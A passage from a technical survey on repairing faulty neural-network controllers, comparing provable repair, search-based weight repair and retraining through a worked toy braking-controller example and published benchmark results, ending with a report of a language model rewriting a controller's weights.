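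If the first-layer weights are also unknown, the inequality contains products of two unknowns and is no longer linear. Changing only the first layer removes the products, but a first-layer weight still sets both the slope of a ReLU unit's output and the distance at which the unit switches off. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) call this coupling in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Changing a weight can switch a unit on or off, which changes the formula for the output at a fixed input. Even for a single layer, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method, by Goldberger and colleagues, could repair only three inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network after running for days.

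### From a region to its corners

The braking rule covers infinitely many distances, and satisfying an inequality at x = 0.4 doesn't guarantee that the rule holds at 0.41. But the toy controller's output is a straight line between x = 0 and x = 0.5, so it is lowest at one of those two points. If the command is at least 0.8 at both, it is at least 0.8 everywhere between them.

The same holds with more inputs. The linear regions are then flat-sided shapes called polytopes, and a linear function on a polytope takes its smallest and largest values at corners. If a specification covers parts of several linear regions, the engineer needs the corners of each part. The proof also holds only if the repair doesn't move the regions. Editing the last layer of the toy controller doesn't move them, because the switching points at 0.5 and 1 depend only on the first layer.

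The hidden units output 1 and 0.5 at x = 0, and 0.5 and 0 at x = 0.5. The whole repair problem is then:

minimise |w1 − 1| + |w2| + |b|

subject to

w1 + 0.5·w2 + b ≥ 0.8

0.5·w1 + b ≥ 0.8

The original weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the inequality for x = 0 but violate the one for x = 0.5 by 0.3. Raising b by 0.3 satisfies it. Using w1 instead would take a change of 0.6, and w2 has no effect at that distance. The smallest repair is therefore b = 0.3, and the solver has proved that it meets the specification and that no smaller repair does. This is the bad repair described at the beginning, which makes the car brake at 0.3 on an empty road.

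Adding two conditions gives a better repair. The first is that the controller must not brake from x = 1 onwards. Both hidden units output 0 there, so y = b, and b must be 0. The second caps the command at 1 when x = 0, which means w1 + 0.5·w2 ≤ 1. With b = 0, the inequality for x = 0.5 requires w1 ≥ 1.6, and the cap then requires w2 ≤ −1.2. The smallest repair is (1.6, −1.2, 0).

Two rounds of retraining with old data produced these same weights, but the engineer now knows, without any search, that the rule holds at every distance up to 0.5. The total change in the weights is 1.8, six times that of the bad repair, so a small change in weights does not reliably mean a small change in behaviour. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, make the same objection to methods that only minimise the weight change. Their own method also minimises the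 error on the original training data.

As after retraining, the car brakes harder than it originally did between 0.5 and 1. Suppose the engineer also requires the command at x = 0.8 to stay at 0.2. With b = 0, this means 0.2·w1 = 0.2, so w1 = 1, which contradicts w1 ≥ 1.6. The solver reports that no solution exists, so the engineer can stop adjusting the last layer.

### Decoupled networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur make every layer as easy to repair as the final layer by using two copies of the network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and only determines which units are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output, but its units switch on and off with their counterparts in the activation channel. Before the repair, the pair computes the same function as the original network. The repair changes one layer of the value channel, so every unit still switches on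 and off at the same inputs.

For a finite list of faulty inputs, the method has four steps:

1. Copy the network into the two channels and pick a layer to repair.
2. For each faulty input x, compute the matrix J of derivatives, which gives the effect of each weight in that layer on the output.
3. Write the requirement on the new output, N(x) + J·Δ, as linear inequalities in the weight changes Δ.
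4. Solve for the smallest Δ and add it to the value channel.

In an ordinary network, N(x) + J·Δ only approximates the new output. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that it is exact in a decoupled network with any common activation function. If the solver finds a solution, the repaired network is correct on every listed input and the change is the smallest possible in that layer. If it finds none, no edit to that layer of the value channel can make the network correct on all of those inputs.

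Repairing whole regions, called polytope repair, requires piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU. The method divides the specified region into pieces on which the network is linear and imposes the requirement at every corner of every piece. If two pieces share a corner, the requirement is imposed there once for each piece, because the two pieces may give different outputs at that corner after the repair.

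A decoupled repair of the toy controller's first layer can make the braking jump. The conditions are the same as before: at least 0.8 up to x = 0.5, at most 1 at x = 0, and no braking from x = 1. The activation channel still switches the first unit off at x = 1, but below that the unit's value can now follow any straight line. The smallest repair that meets the conditions gives y = 1 − 0.4x, which is still 0.6 just before x = 1 and then drops to 0. A car approaching the obstacle would therefore jump from no braking to 0.6. Requiring the line to reach 0 at x = 1 leaves no solution, because a straight line that starts no higher than 1 and ends at 0 can't be above 0.5 at x = 0.5, where at least 0.8 is required. An ordinary ReLU network never jumps like this. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, consider decoupled networks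 unusable for robot control because of such jumps.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest test was on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. Before repair, it correctly classified 18.6% of 752 photographs that image networks commonly get wrong. After repair, it classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning also corrected all the errors, but reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the batch size.

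The 5.3-point loss came from repairing the best of ten layers. Repairing the worst one led to a 58.8-point loss, two layers provably had no repair, and the solver ran out of time on another. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, but finding it by trying all ten in sequence would take over four hours. The researchers also chose that layer using the same ordinary images on which they measured the loss, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

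One fine-tuning run did better than provable repair on a recogniser of handwritten digits. The specification required the right answer at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it. The better of two provable layer repairs raised accuracy on the wider set of foggy images by 46 points but lowered accuracy on clear images by 5.9 points. The best fine-tuning run took under two seconds, gaining 60 points on foggy images and losing 3.2 on clear ones. Another run, with a higher learning rate, gained 37.7 points on foggy images and lost 31.4 on clear ones. Provable repair has no learning rate to tune, and only it guarantees the right answer between the sampled points on each line.

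The test closest to a control task used a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, with five inputs and 13,350 parameters. The network broke a safety rule that allows either of two advisories in certain situations. A linear program can't express "either", so at each corner the researchers required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher. They repaired ten flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds by editing the last layer, the only one for which the program had a solution. The repair also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside those slices and broke none of 5,466 correct cases. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more violations, 5,250, but broke 650 of the correct cases.

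The 290 remaining violations don't contradict the proof, because it covers only flat slices of the five-dimensional region in the safety rule, and those slices take up none of the region's volume. The researchers used slices because the number of linear regions grows roughly as mⁿ, where m is the number of units and n the number of dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, 300 units give about 90,000 linear regions in a plane and over two trillion in five dimensions.

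### Patching one linear region

Changing a weight usually changes a network's output for many inputs. REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network for each faulty linear region. Each added network combines a support network and a patch. The support network outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 within a narrow band outside it. The patch is a linear function that corrects the output wherever the support network is active. A linear program over the region's corners finds the patch that changes the output least.

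In the toy controller, the faulty region runs from x = 0 to x = 0.5. Adding 0.6x to the output there works because it adds the required 0.3 at x = 0.5 and nothing at x = 0, where the cap allows no increase. Outside the region, the car behaves as it did before the repair.

| Proved repair of the toy controller | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.51 | x = 0.8 | x = 0.99 | x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
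| Original, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Last layer, braking rule only | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Last layer, all conditions | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0 |
| First layer, decoupled | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Local patch | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |

The local patch is the only repair in the table that leaves the command at 0.8 unchanged, which no last-layer edit could do. But the command now falls from 0.8 to 0.49 within 0.01 units of distance. The function is still continuous, but to a passenger the drop would feel almost like a jump. A wider band would make the drop more gradual but change more of the old behaviour.

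REASSURE guarantees the repair across the entire linear region that contains a faulty input, not just at that input. It also guarantees that any effect outside that region stays within a narrow band. But the network grows with every patch, and a fault that spreads over thousands of linear regions needs thousands of patches. Majd, Clark and colleagues doubt that the approach will scale to controllers with many inputs.

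### Keeping the architecture

Decoupled networks and patches both produce a different kind of network, which existing hardware or software may not run. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) keep the architecture and edit only the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. To keep the problem linear, they decide in advance which units should be on at each repair point and add inequalities that hold the units to that pattern.

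In their example, a network with three hidden units outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, and both outputs must be within 0.1 of zero. The solver changes one first-layer weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which makes the outputs 0.1 and −0.1. The same single hidden unit is active at both inputs before and after the edit.

To repair a whole region, the method imposes the same pattern on all the corners. The region then lies inside a single linear region of the repaired network, so if the corners meet the specification, the whole region does. The method doesn't need to list the linear regions of the original network, so it isn't confined to flat slices. The number of corners can still be a problem, since a box has 32 in five dimensions and over a million in twenty.

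The inequalities are stricter than the specification. They rule out any repair in which a unit would have to switch, so a repair may still exist when the solver finds no solution. For decoupled networks, however, a failed search proves that no repair to that layer exists. The stricter inequalities make repair faster and more scalable. Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, repairs large image classifiers such as VGG19 and ResNet152, and they report that it is more efficient and generalises better than both decoupled repair and REASSURE.

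### Repairs of controllers

Linear programs work because something other than the solver determines which units are on. A mixed-integer program lets the solver choose. Majd, Zhou and colleagues introduced this kind of repair in 2021 and tried it on a mobile robot's controller, among other small networks. Each ReLU unit gets a switch φ, which is either 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input, h its output, and l and u are known lower and upper limits on z, the constraints are

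h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·φ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − φ)

Setting the switch φ to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver looks for switches and weights that meet the safety rule while keeping the network's error on its training data low. It can also handle "either/or" rules. But every unit needs a separate switch for every sample, so one layer of 256 units with 1,000 samples needs 256,000 switches. If the repair changes only the last layer, no switches are needed, and the problem becomes a much easier quadratic program.

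In their 2023 paper, Majd, Clark and colleagues applied the method to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The controller, with three hidden layers of 32 units, reads sensors on the leg and chooses the ankle angle. The researchers tested a limit on the angle, a limit on how much it may change between steps, and a rule that keeps the ankle and thigh out of a harmful combination of angles. They used 150 samples for the repairs and a separate set of 2,000 for testing. The table gives the percentage of violations fixed, followed by the percentage of safe test samples that became unsafe.

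| Rule | Mixed-integer repair | REASSURE | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle limit | 99 / 0.09 | 97 / 0 | 97 / 0.95 | 98 / 0.65 |
| Limit on change | 98 / 0.19 | 19 / 85 | 88 / 2.47 | 98 / 0.28 |
| Harmful combination | 93 / 0.11 | no solution | 72 / 0.27 | 76 / 0.12 |

Mixed-integer repair clearly outperformed the other methods only on the "either/or" rule. On the other two rules, retraining did almost as well in less time. REASSURE did badly on the limit on change, possibly because such a rule forbids steep edges like the one in the toy example. The comparison leaves out decoupled repair because the available code did not run on this problem. Majd and colleagues attribute this to the method's limit of two input dimensions, but that limit applies to region repair, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's method for individual inputs worked on colour photographs.

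A volunteer without an amputation also walked on the device for ten minutes to test the limits on the angle and on its rate of change, and the repaired controllers stayed within bounds. Repairing the last layer, which is the easy version of the problem, was impossible for two of the three rules, the limit on the rate of change and the harmful combination.

In the largest test, the network had 256 units in each hidden layer and the repair used 1,000 samples. The researchers stopped the solver after 10 hours and took the best solution it had found, which fixed every violation among the repair samples. The proof covers only those samples. To extend the proof, they propose alternating the repair with a verifier that returns new violations, which is the retraining loop from the previous section with a solver in place of training. If that loop ends, the rule holds on the whole specified region,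 but they don't prove that it will end. They also found that in a network with 64 units per hidden layer, repairing ten well-chosen units for 30 minutes came close to the result of a full six-hour repair.

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) avoids the switches by using a network that is easy to repair. Its two-level lattice controller contains a list of linear functions, divided into groups. The controller takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minimums. Each linear piece of its behaviour is therefore one entry in the list, with its own weights, so when a state leads to danger, the engineer can look up which entry was responsible.

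The repair solves two convex problems, a class that includes linear programs and that solvers also handle efficiently. One changes the faulty linear function so that the next state is safe. The other adjusts the remaining functions so that the minimums and maximums still select the repaired one at that state. To protect starting states that were already safe, the method limits how far the system can move. If β bounds the first step and L bounds the growth from one step to the next, then over T steps

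β·(1 + L + L² + … + L^T) ≤ distance from the safe starts to the unsafe set

The researchers tested this on a simulated car driving at 0.3 metres per second, whose controller had 50 linear functions in 10 groups. They had corrupted 25 of the controller's 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer into a forbidden area. The two problems took 1.89 and 6.53 seconds to solve, and with the repaired controller the car avoided the area from the one state that the repair targeted.

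The result is narrow. It covers seven steps of a hundredth of a second, in which the car drives about two centimetres. With β = 0.0865 and L = 1.4243, the left side comes to 3.25, the full distance to the forbidden area, so the bound is extremely cautious and would fail over a longer horizon. At the repaired state, the steering command went from about 0.5 to −9.9 radians per second. At that turning rate, the car would drive in a circle with a radius of three centimetres. This counts as a valid repair because the model sets no limit on steering, a missing constraint like the one in the empty-road problem.

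### Provable repair in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has repaired much larger networks, mostly by going back to editing the last layer. PRoViT uses a solver to repair vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, and guarantees correct answers on a chosen set of images. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) uses PRoViT as a baseline for its search-based repair method. The model in those experiments has 12 blocks, each with a hidden layer of 3,072 units, twelve times as wide as the layers in the largest prosthesis test.

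PRoViT changes only the final layer of that network, which turns 768 numbers into a score for each class. With 100 classes, the linear program has 76,800 weights to solve for, and the earlier layers only supply fixed inputs, so they don't need piecewise-linear units. One variant fine-tunes the final layer briefly and then uses the linear program to fix any remaining errors. As with any last-layer repair, if the earlier layers give nearly the same 768 numbers for two images that need different answers, the final weights have to change drastically, and if the numbers are identical, no repair exists.

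Other methods prove results over regions using bounds instead of exact corners. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair classifiers that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute. They use interval bound propagation, a fast method that replaces each number in the network with a range certain to contain it. They report that the repair generalised at rates of up to 95.93% across whole datasets and 93.16% across all possible inputs.

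However, the ranges can be much too wide. In the repaired toy controller, when x is at most 0.5, h1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and h2 between 0 and 0.5. Treating h1 and h2 as independent gives a range of 0.2 to 1.6 for the command 1.6·h1 − 1.2·h2, while the true range is 0.8 to 1. The bounds are therefore too loose to confirm that the repair is correct, and a method that relies on them has to split the region into smaller pieces or aim for a larger safety margin.

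*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) works backwards from a set of outputs to its preimage, the set of inputs that the network maps to those outputs. Its framework, ProRepair, addresses hidden backdoors, adversarial attacks and violations of safety rules. It aims to improve on earlier methods, which lacked guarantees, scaled poorly or took too much computation.

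The image and fairness results don't transfer directly to controllers. A last-layer repair can shift a classifier's scores a good deal without harm, as long as the correct class still scores highest. But a controller's output is the action itself, so every shift changes what the machine does. The proofs also cover only single outputs, not whole runs, except for the lattice method's, which covers a short horizon.

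### The access that editing needs

Every provable method in this section needs the exact weights and the architecture. Without them, an engineer can't compute the hidden units' outputs, which the inequalities treat as known numbers, or locate the corners of the linear regions. Approximate weights may not be enough, because the smallest repair usually puts the output right on the limit. If the toy controller's hardware stores w1 as 1.59 instead of 1.6, the command at x = 0.5 is 0.795, which is below the 0.8 limit, and the proof no longer applies. Asking the solver for 0.82 instead of 0.8 would leave room for rounding.

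The engineer also needs write access to the network. Architecture-preserving and mixed-integer repairs change only the values of existing weights, so they suit a device that accepts weight updates. REASSURE has to add units, and a decoupled network needs software that can run two channels.

Unlike retraining, the linear-program methods don't need the original training data. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider this a major advantage because that data is often private or lost. Mixed-integer repair loses part of this advantage because it uses training samples to preserve old behaviour. With the other methods, the engineer has to write conditions to preserve that behaviour, just as the toy controller needed a condition for the empty road.

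## Can faulty weights be found by search, and does that beat retraining?

Search-based repair changes only a small number of weights. Fault localisation first picks out the weights that seem most responsible for a failure, then a search algorithm tries new values for them until the failing cases pass or time runs out. Unlike provable repair, this gives no guarantee, but it doesn't need linear constraints, so an engineer can use it with any test that a computer can run and score.

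The idea of searching for faulty weights comes from debugging ordinary software, where a line of code that runs in failing tests but seldom in passing ones is likely to be faulty. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) applied this idea to image classifiers, and much of the later work builds on its method.

### Scoring each weight

Arachne starts with a set of inputs that the network gets wrong and a set that it gets right. For every weight, it computes two numbers on each set. The gradient loss, |∂L/∂w|, is how steeply the error changes when the weight changes. The forward impact is how much the weight contributes to the output at present. For a weight w_ij that carries the activation o_i of one unit to unit j in the next layer, it is

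forward impact = ( o_i·w_ij / Σ_l o_l·w_lj ) · ∂O/∂o_j

The fraction is the share of unit j's input that arrives through this weight, and the derivative is the effect of unit j on the output O. Arachne divides each measure for the failing inputs by one plus the same measure for the passing inputs, which favours weights that matter to the failing inputs but little to the passing ones. It then keeps the Pareto front, dropping a weight only if another weight beats it on both measures.

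In the toy braking controller, x = 0.4 is the failing case and x = 0.1 is the passing one. The loss is the square of the brake command's shortfall below 0.8, and b is treated as a weight on a constant input of 1. The scores for the last layer are as follows.

| Weight | Current value | Gradient loss | Forward impact | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | Yes |
| w2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | No |
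| b | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Yes |

Localisation rejects w2, but the good repair from the earlier sections, (1.6, −1.2, 0), needs a nonzero w2. With w2 stuck at 0, no values of w1 and b meet all three requirements at once: enough braking up to x = 0.5, a command of at most 1 at x = 0, and no braking on an empty road. The scores measure how much each weight contributes to the current fault, and a weight of zero contributes nothing, even if changing it would help in a repair.

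### Trying new values

Arachne usually selects fewer than 30 weights and searches for their new values with differential evolution. This algorithm keeps a population of candidates, here 100 of them, each a list of values for the selected weights. To make a new candidate v, it picks three others at random, p, q and r, and computes

v = p + F·(q − r)

with F drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. Only some of the values change in this way, about 70% on average. The new candidate replaces an old one if it scores at least as well, and the process repeats for up to 100 generations. The algorithm only ever compares scores, so it needs no gradients.

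Suppose three candidates for (w1, b) in the toy controller are (1.2, 0.1), (1.5, 0) and (1.1, 0.2), and F is 0.5. The new candidate is then (1.4, 0). It brakes at 0.84 when x = 0.4 and doesn't brake on an empty road, so it passes both of those tests. It brakes at only 0.7 when x = 0.5, but the search can't detect this without a test there.

Arachne scores each candidate by summing over the failing and passing inputs. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 1/(1 + loss), and the originally failing inputs count ten times as much by default. The total therefore rises as a wrong answer gets closer to being right, which guides the search, but it doesn't rise when a correct answer becomes more confident.

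Sohn and colleagues used Arachne on specific confusions, such as images of one class that a network mistakes for another. On average, its repairs also corrected 61.3% of unseen errors of the same kind. Apricot, a method that alternates retraining with weight adjustments, corrected 10.2% and took tens of times longer. But Apricot was at a disadvantage because it aims to improve overall accuracy and because the researchers, to save time, cut its extra training from 20 passes through the data to five. In their first version, which searched only the last layer, they suggest using Arachne to patch a network until someone can retrain it properly. They don't present it as a replacement for training.

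### Scoring whole runs

Arachne requires the correct output for every input, which is usually unknown for a controller. ContrRep, the search-based method by Lyu and colleagues described in the first section, avoids this requirement by scoring each candidate by the share of simulated runs that meet the specification.

The search can set each suspicious weight to anything between half and double its original value. A weight of 2 can move between 1 and 4, and a weight of −1 between −2 and −0.5. This prevents extreme changes, but it also means that no weight can change sign, and a weight of zero, like w2 in the toy controller, can't change at all.

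Scoring candidates this way takes a lot of simulation. Repairing ten weights with 50 candidates per generation, 50 generations and 100 tests requires 250,000 simulated runs. A faster version of ContrRep uses the robustness score to skip some of these runs. It runs the failing tests in order, starting with the one that came closest to passing, and stops at the first one the candidate doesn't fix, on the assumption that the worse ones would fail too. It runs the passing tests starting with the one closest to failing, and stops at the first one that still passes.

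In an example from Lyu and colleagues' slides, four tests originally pass with scores of 2, 4, 9 and 12, and four fail with scores of −1, −3, −5 and −10. The candidate breaks the test at 2 but not the one at 4, so the method counts 4, 9 and 12 as passes. It fixes the tests at −1 and −3 but not the one at −5, so the method counts −5 and −10 as failures. The method therefore estimates five passes out of eight, using five simulations instead of eight.

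The researchers tested ContrRep on two cruise controllers and two fuel controllers, with between 450 and 1,800 weights. They started with controllers that passed all 100 tests and damaged each one by giving ten weights random values. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed over ten repairs. In the last two columns, the list of suspicious weights included four that were not faulty.

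| Controller | Damaged | Full search | Fast search | Full search, 4 extra weights | Fast search, 4 extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 20 | 80.6 | 77.3 | 91.5 | 81.5 |
| Cruise control 2 | 24 | 80.5 | 83.3 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Fuel control 1 | 52 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 82.6 | 66.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 35 | 72.9 | 50.7 | 59.6 | 57.4 |

Every repair setting improved the average, and the fast search cut the number of simulations by a factor of about two to six. Extra weights sometimes helped, probably because the population grows with the number of weights, so the search tries more candidates. The fitness function allows a repair to break tests that had passed. The cruise-control repairs broke almost none, but in the second fuel controller, the full search with four extra weights broke about 13 of the 35 tests (36%) that still passed after the damage.

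These are favourable conditions for a repair. The researchers gave the search a list that always contained all ten damaged weights, instead of running fault localisation. They also scored the repairs on the same 100 tests that had guided the search, so the results don't show how the controllers would do on new runs. A perfect repair certainly existed, because undoing the damage would have been one, although the limits on each weight may have prevented the search from reaching it. An ordinary trained controller that fails in a few situations may have no perfect repair.

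ContrRep's experiments also don't compare it with retraining. AutoRepair, the retraining method described earlier, was tested on the same two kinds of system, but its cruise and fuel controllers were already safe in at least 84% of runs before the repair. The two sets of results therefore can't show which approach is better for controllers.

### Sixteen methods on the same images

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares 16 methods for repairing image classifiers, using five datasets and networks of 8 to 249 layers. Some earlier papers had repaired or tuned their networks with data from the test set, so the researchers used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test.

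Repair methods differ in how much of the network they target. Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, layer-level methods change or patch particular layers, and neuron-level methods, including Arachne, look for faulty units or weights.

| Kind of method | Relative change in accuracy | Share of errors fixed | Share of all test images newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level (6 methods) | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
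| Layer-level (2 methods) | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level (8 methods) | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

The last two columns have different denominators. In a network that is right 90% of the time, fixing 15% of the errors raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and newly misclassifying 1.5% of all images cancels that gain. Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that produced usable results, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy. Ten of those 11 used model-level methods.

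Retraining did better than search on average, but the average probably overstates how well it did. In five further cases, all involving model-level methods, a repair reduced accuracy by more than 10%. You et al. mark these as corrupted and give no accuracy figures, so the average of +0.17% presumably leaves them out. One of these methods, Editable Training, corrupted the network on three of the five datasets.

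Other methods could not run on some networks. REASSURE, the patching method from the previous section, needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, and it ran on only two of the five datasets. The other layer-level method ran out of memory on the largest network. Neither worked on all five datasets, whereas three of the six model-level methods and five of the eight neuron-level methods did. The layer-level averages therefore rest on very few results. They are also weak evidence about provable repair in general, because the study includes neither decoupled networks nor architecture-preserving repair.

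Methods that changed the network more tended to fix more errors but also break more correct predictions. Editable Training fixed 36.49% of the errors where it worked, but it broke the network's predictions on 12.39% of the test images. GenMuNN, which makes small random mutations, broke almost no predictions but fixed no errors on four of the five datasets, so a low regression rate alone doesn't show that a method is good at repair.

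Repairs also affected how easily an attacker could fool the network with adversarial examples. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, gave some of the largest accuracy gains but made networks easier to fool. Arachne ranked among the three worst methods for robustness on three datasets. You et al. suspect that both methods overfit to the few failing images that guide the repair. Apricot and Editable Training were much more robust, and on the simplest network they reduced the success rate of attacks by 70% and 80%.

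In tests by You and colleagues, Arachne fixed 12.7% of all the network's errors on handwritten digits but only 0.34% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 61.3% from Arachne's original tests is compatible with these results because it counted only errors of the kind that each repair targeted. An engineer who wants to stop a classifier from mistaking stop signs for speed limits would care more about that narrower figure.

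Search is also not always faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Arachne took 19 minutes and Apricot took over nine days, while FSGMix, which fine-tunes the network on altered copies of its training images, took 13 minutes.

### How many weights to change

RepTran, by Ishimoto and colleagues, adapts Arachne to vision transformers. It adds a score for each hidden unit, which is high if the unit is very active on misclassified images and its activity varies either more or less on those images than on correctly classified ones. RepTran multiplies Arachne's two measures by this score, combines the results and selects the top 472 weights in the last block. Differential evolution then searches for new values as before.

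RepTran corrected 74.7% of the targeted errors on unseen images, and the original Arachne corrected 17.1%. Most of this difference comes from the number of weights each method selected, which was 472 for RepTran and an average of 11 for Arachne. When Arachne also selected 472, it did almost as well as RepTran, so RepTran's added score for hidden units made little difference. Localisation clearly helped, since changing 472 random weights corrected only 8.3% of the errors.

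In its best case, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 targeted errors but broke 0.9% of the roughly 9,100 images that the network had classified correctly, which adds about 80 new mistakes. That could be worthwhile if the targeted errors were dangerous and the new ones were not. Changing the weight of the failing images in the fitness function over a tenfold range had no significant effect on the repair rate or the break rate, so an engineer can't rely on that setting to prevent regressions.

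Ishimoto and colleagues also compared RepTran with fine-tuning the same part of the network. Fine-tuning corrected 10% more errors than RepTran and took 84% less time, but it caused 20% more errors on images the network had previously classified correctly. PRoViT, which combines brief fine-tuning with a linear program, corrected 5% more errors than RepTran and caused 20% fewer new ones, but took 51% longer. None of the three was best on every measure. The comparison covers only small groups of errors, each with 8 to 42 test images.

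SHARPEN, the method in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, localises faults with Shapley values. In game theory, these divide a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds, averaged over all the orders in which they could have joined. Computing them exactly for a neural network would take far too long, so SHARPEN approximates them with a single backward pass. It ranks the layers first, then the units inside the most suspicious layers.

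The search then uses CMA-ES, an algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. CMA-ES also learns which weights need to change together, which ordinary differential evolution doesn't model explicitly. The objective combines the remaining fault, lost accuracy, changes in the units' activity and the size of the weight changes.

Finding the right units to repair seems to matter more than the choice of search algorithm. One test involved a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. Repairing the units that SHARPEN ranked highest reduced the backdoor's success rate by 99%, while repairing the same number of random units reduced it by 0.5%. The difference was smaller in a much simpler network that predicted people's incomes, where SHARPEN reduced racial unfairness by 91% and repairing random units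 reduced it by 36%. In the fairness tests, replacing CMA-ES with another derivative-free algorithm increased the average reduction in unfairness from 78% to 87%, but reduced accuracy more.

To find a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack. Someone who still has the clean version could often use that instead. SHARPEN also reduced the success rate of adversarial examples by 95% or more, but the researchers had made those examples to fool the original network. As the Go experiments showed, an attacker who can search for weaknesses in the repaired network may find new ones.

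### From classifiers to controllers

The trade-off between fixing faulty behaviours and breaking correct ones probably also applies to controllers, because it comes from changing weights that many behaviours share. ContrRep's results on fuel control show the same pattern. The poor results on large image networks are less worrying, since many controllers are much smaller.

The finding that retraining beats search carries over less well to controllers. Every method in the study by You and colleagues could use images with known labels, whereas retraining a controller on its failures often means finding the right actions first, as AutoRepair does. ContrRep skips that step but has to run simulations instead. If the correct actions are already available, the classifier results are a reason to try fine-tuning first. Otherwise, search may take less effort, although none of these studies compared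 the two on the same faulty controller.

### The access that search needs

Localisation requires reading the weights and recording hidden-unit activity, and Arachne, RepTran and SHARPEN also need a backward pass. The term "derivative-free" applies only to SHARPEN's search, not to its localisation. An engineer without gradients could still try random weights, but the experiments with RepTran and SHARPEN suggest that this rarely works in large networks.

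The search also requires write access, because it must install each candidate's weights before scoring them. ContrRep does this 2,500 times to repair ten weights. The engineer can run the search on a copy and transfer the final values to the machine once. As with ISAR, a provider's fine-tuning service would not be enough. The candidates could come from a language model instead of an evolutionary algorithm.

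Search needs a set of failing cases and a set of passing ones, but not the original training data. For a controller, it also needs a simulator, but not the plant's equations, since ContrRep treats the plant as a black box. The controller itself can't be a black box, because someone who sees only its inputs and outputs can measure the fitness of the current weights but can't try any others.

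## Can a language model repair a controller by rewriting its weights?

The repair methods described so far follow procedures that people designed in advance. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads a network's weights, works out what they compute, and writes new values for some of them, without gradient descent. The term comes from *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post that four MIT researchers published on 2 November 2026. Their experiments used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

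The toy braking controller shows what this kind of reasoning could add. A linear program can't edit both of its layers at once, but someone who understands what each hidden unit does can. The first unit sets how hard the car brakes between 0.5 and 1, and the second can bend the line at 0.5. Suppose the command should stay at 0.2 when x = 0.8 but rise to 0.8 when x = 0.5. A line through those two points reaches zero at x = 0.9, so the first unit should switch off there instead of at 1. Below 0.5, the second unit has to flatten the line to keep the command from exceeding 1. The result is

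y = 2·ReLU(0.9 − x) − 1.6·ReLU(0.5 − x)

This controller brakes at 1 when x = 0, at 0.8 when x = 0.5, at 0.2 when x = 0.8, and not at all from x = 0.9 onwards. It has no jumps and no extra units. None of the proved repairs of the toy controller has all of these properties. But the reasoning comes with no guarantee, so somebody still has to check the answer.

### A car and a tractor

Takehi and colleagues tried this kind of repair on a controller for a simulated car in Kinetix, a physics game. The car has to back up and then jump over a red strip to reach its goal. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that before the repair, the controller, which was trained by reinforcement learning, never got the car across in 256 episodes.

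Honnibal (2026) explains in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra worked from the raw weights and a recording of one failed episode, and could run neither code nor the network. In a single reply, it rewrote about 6,000 of the roughly 172,000 weights (3.5%). The car then backed up, jumped the strip and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

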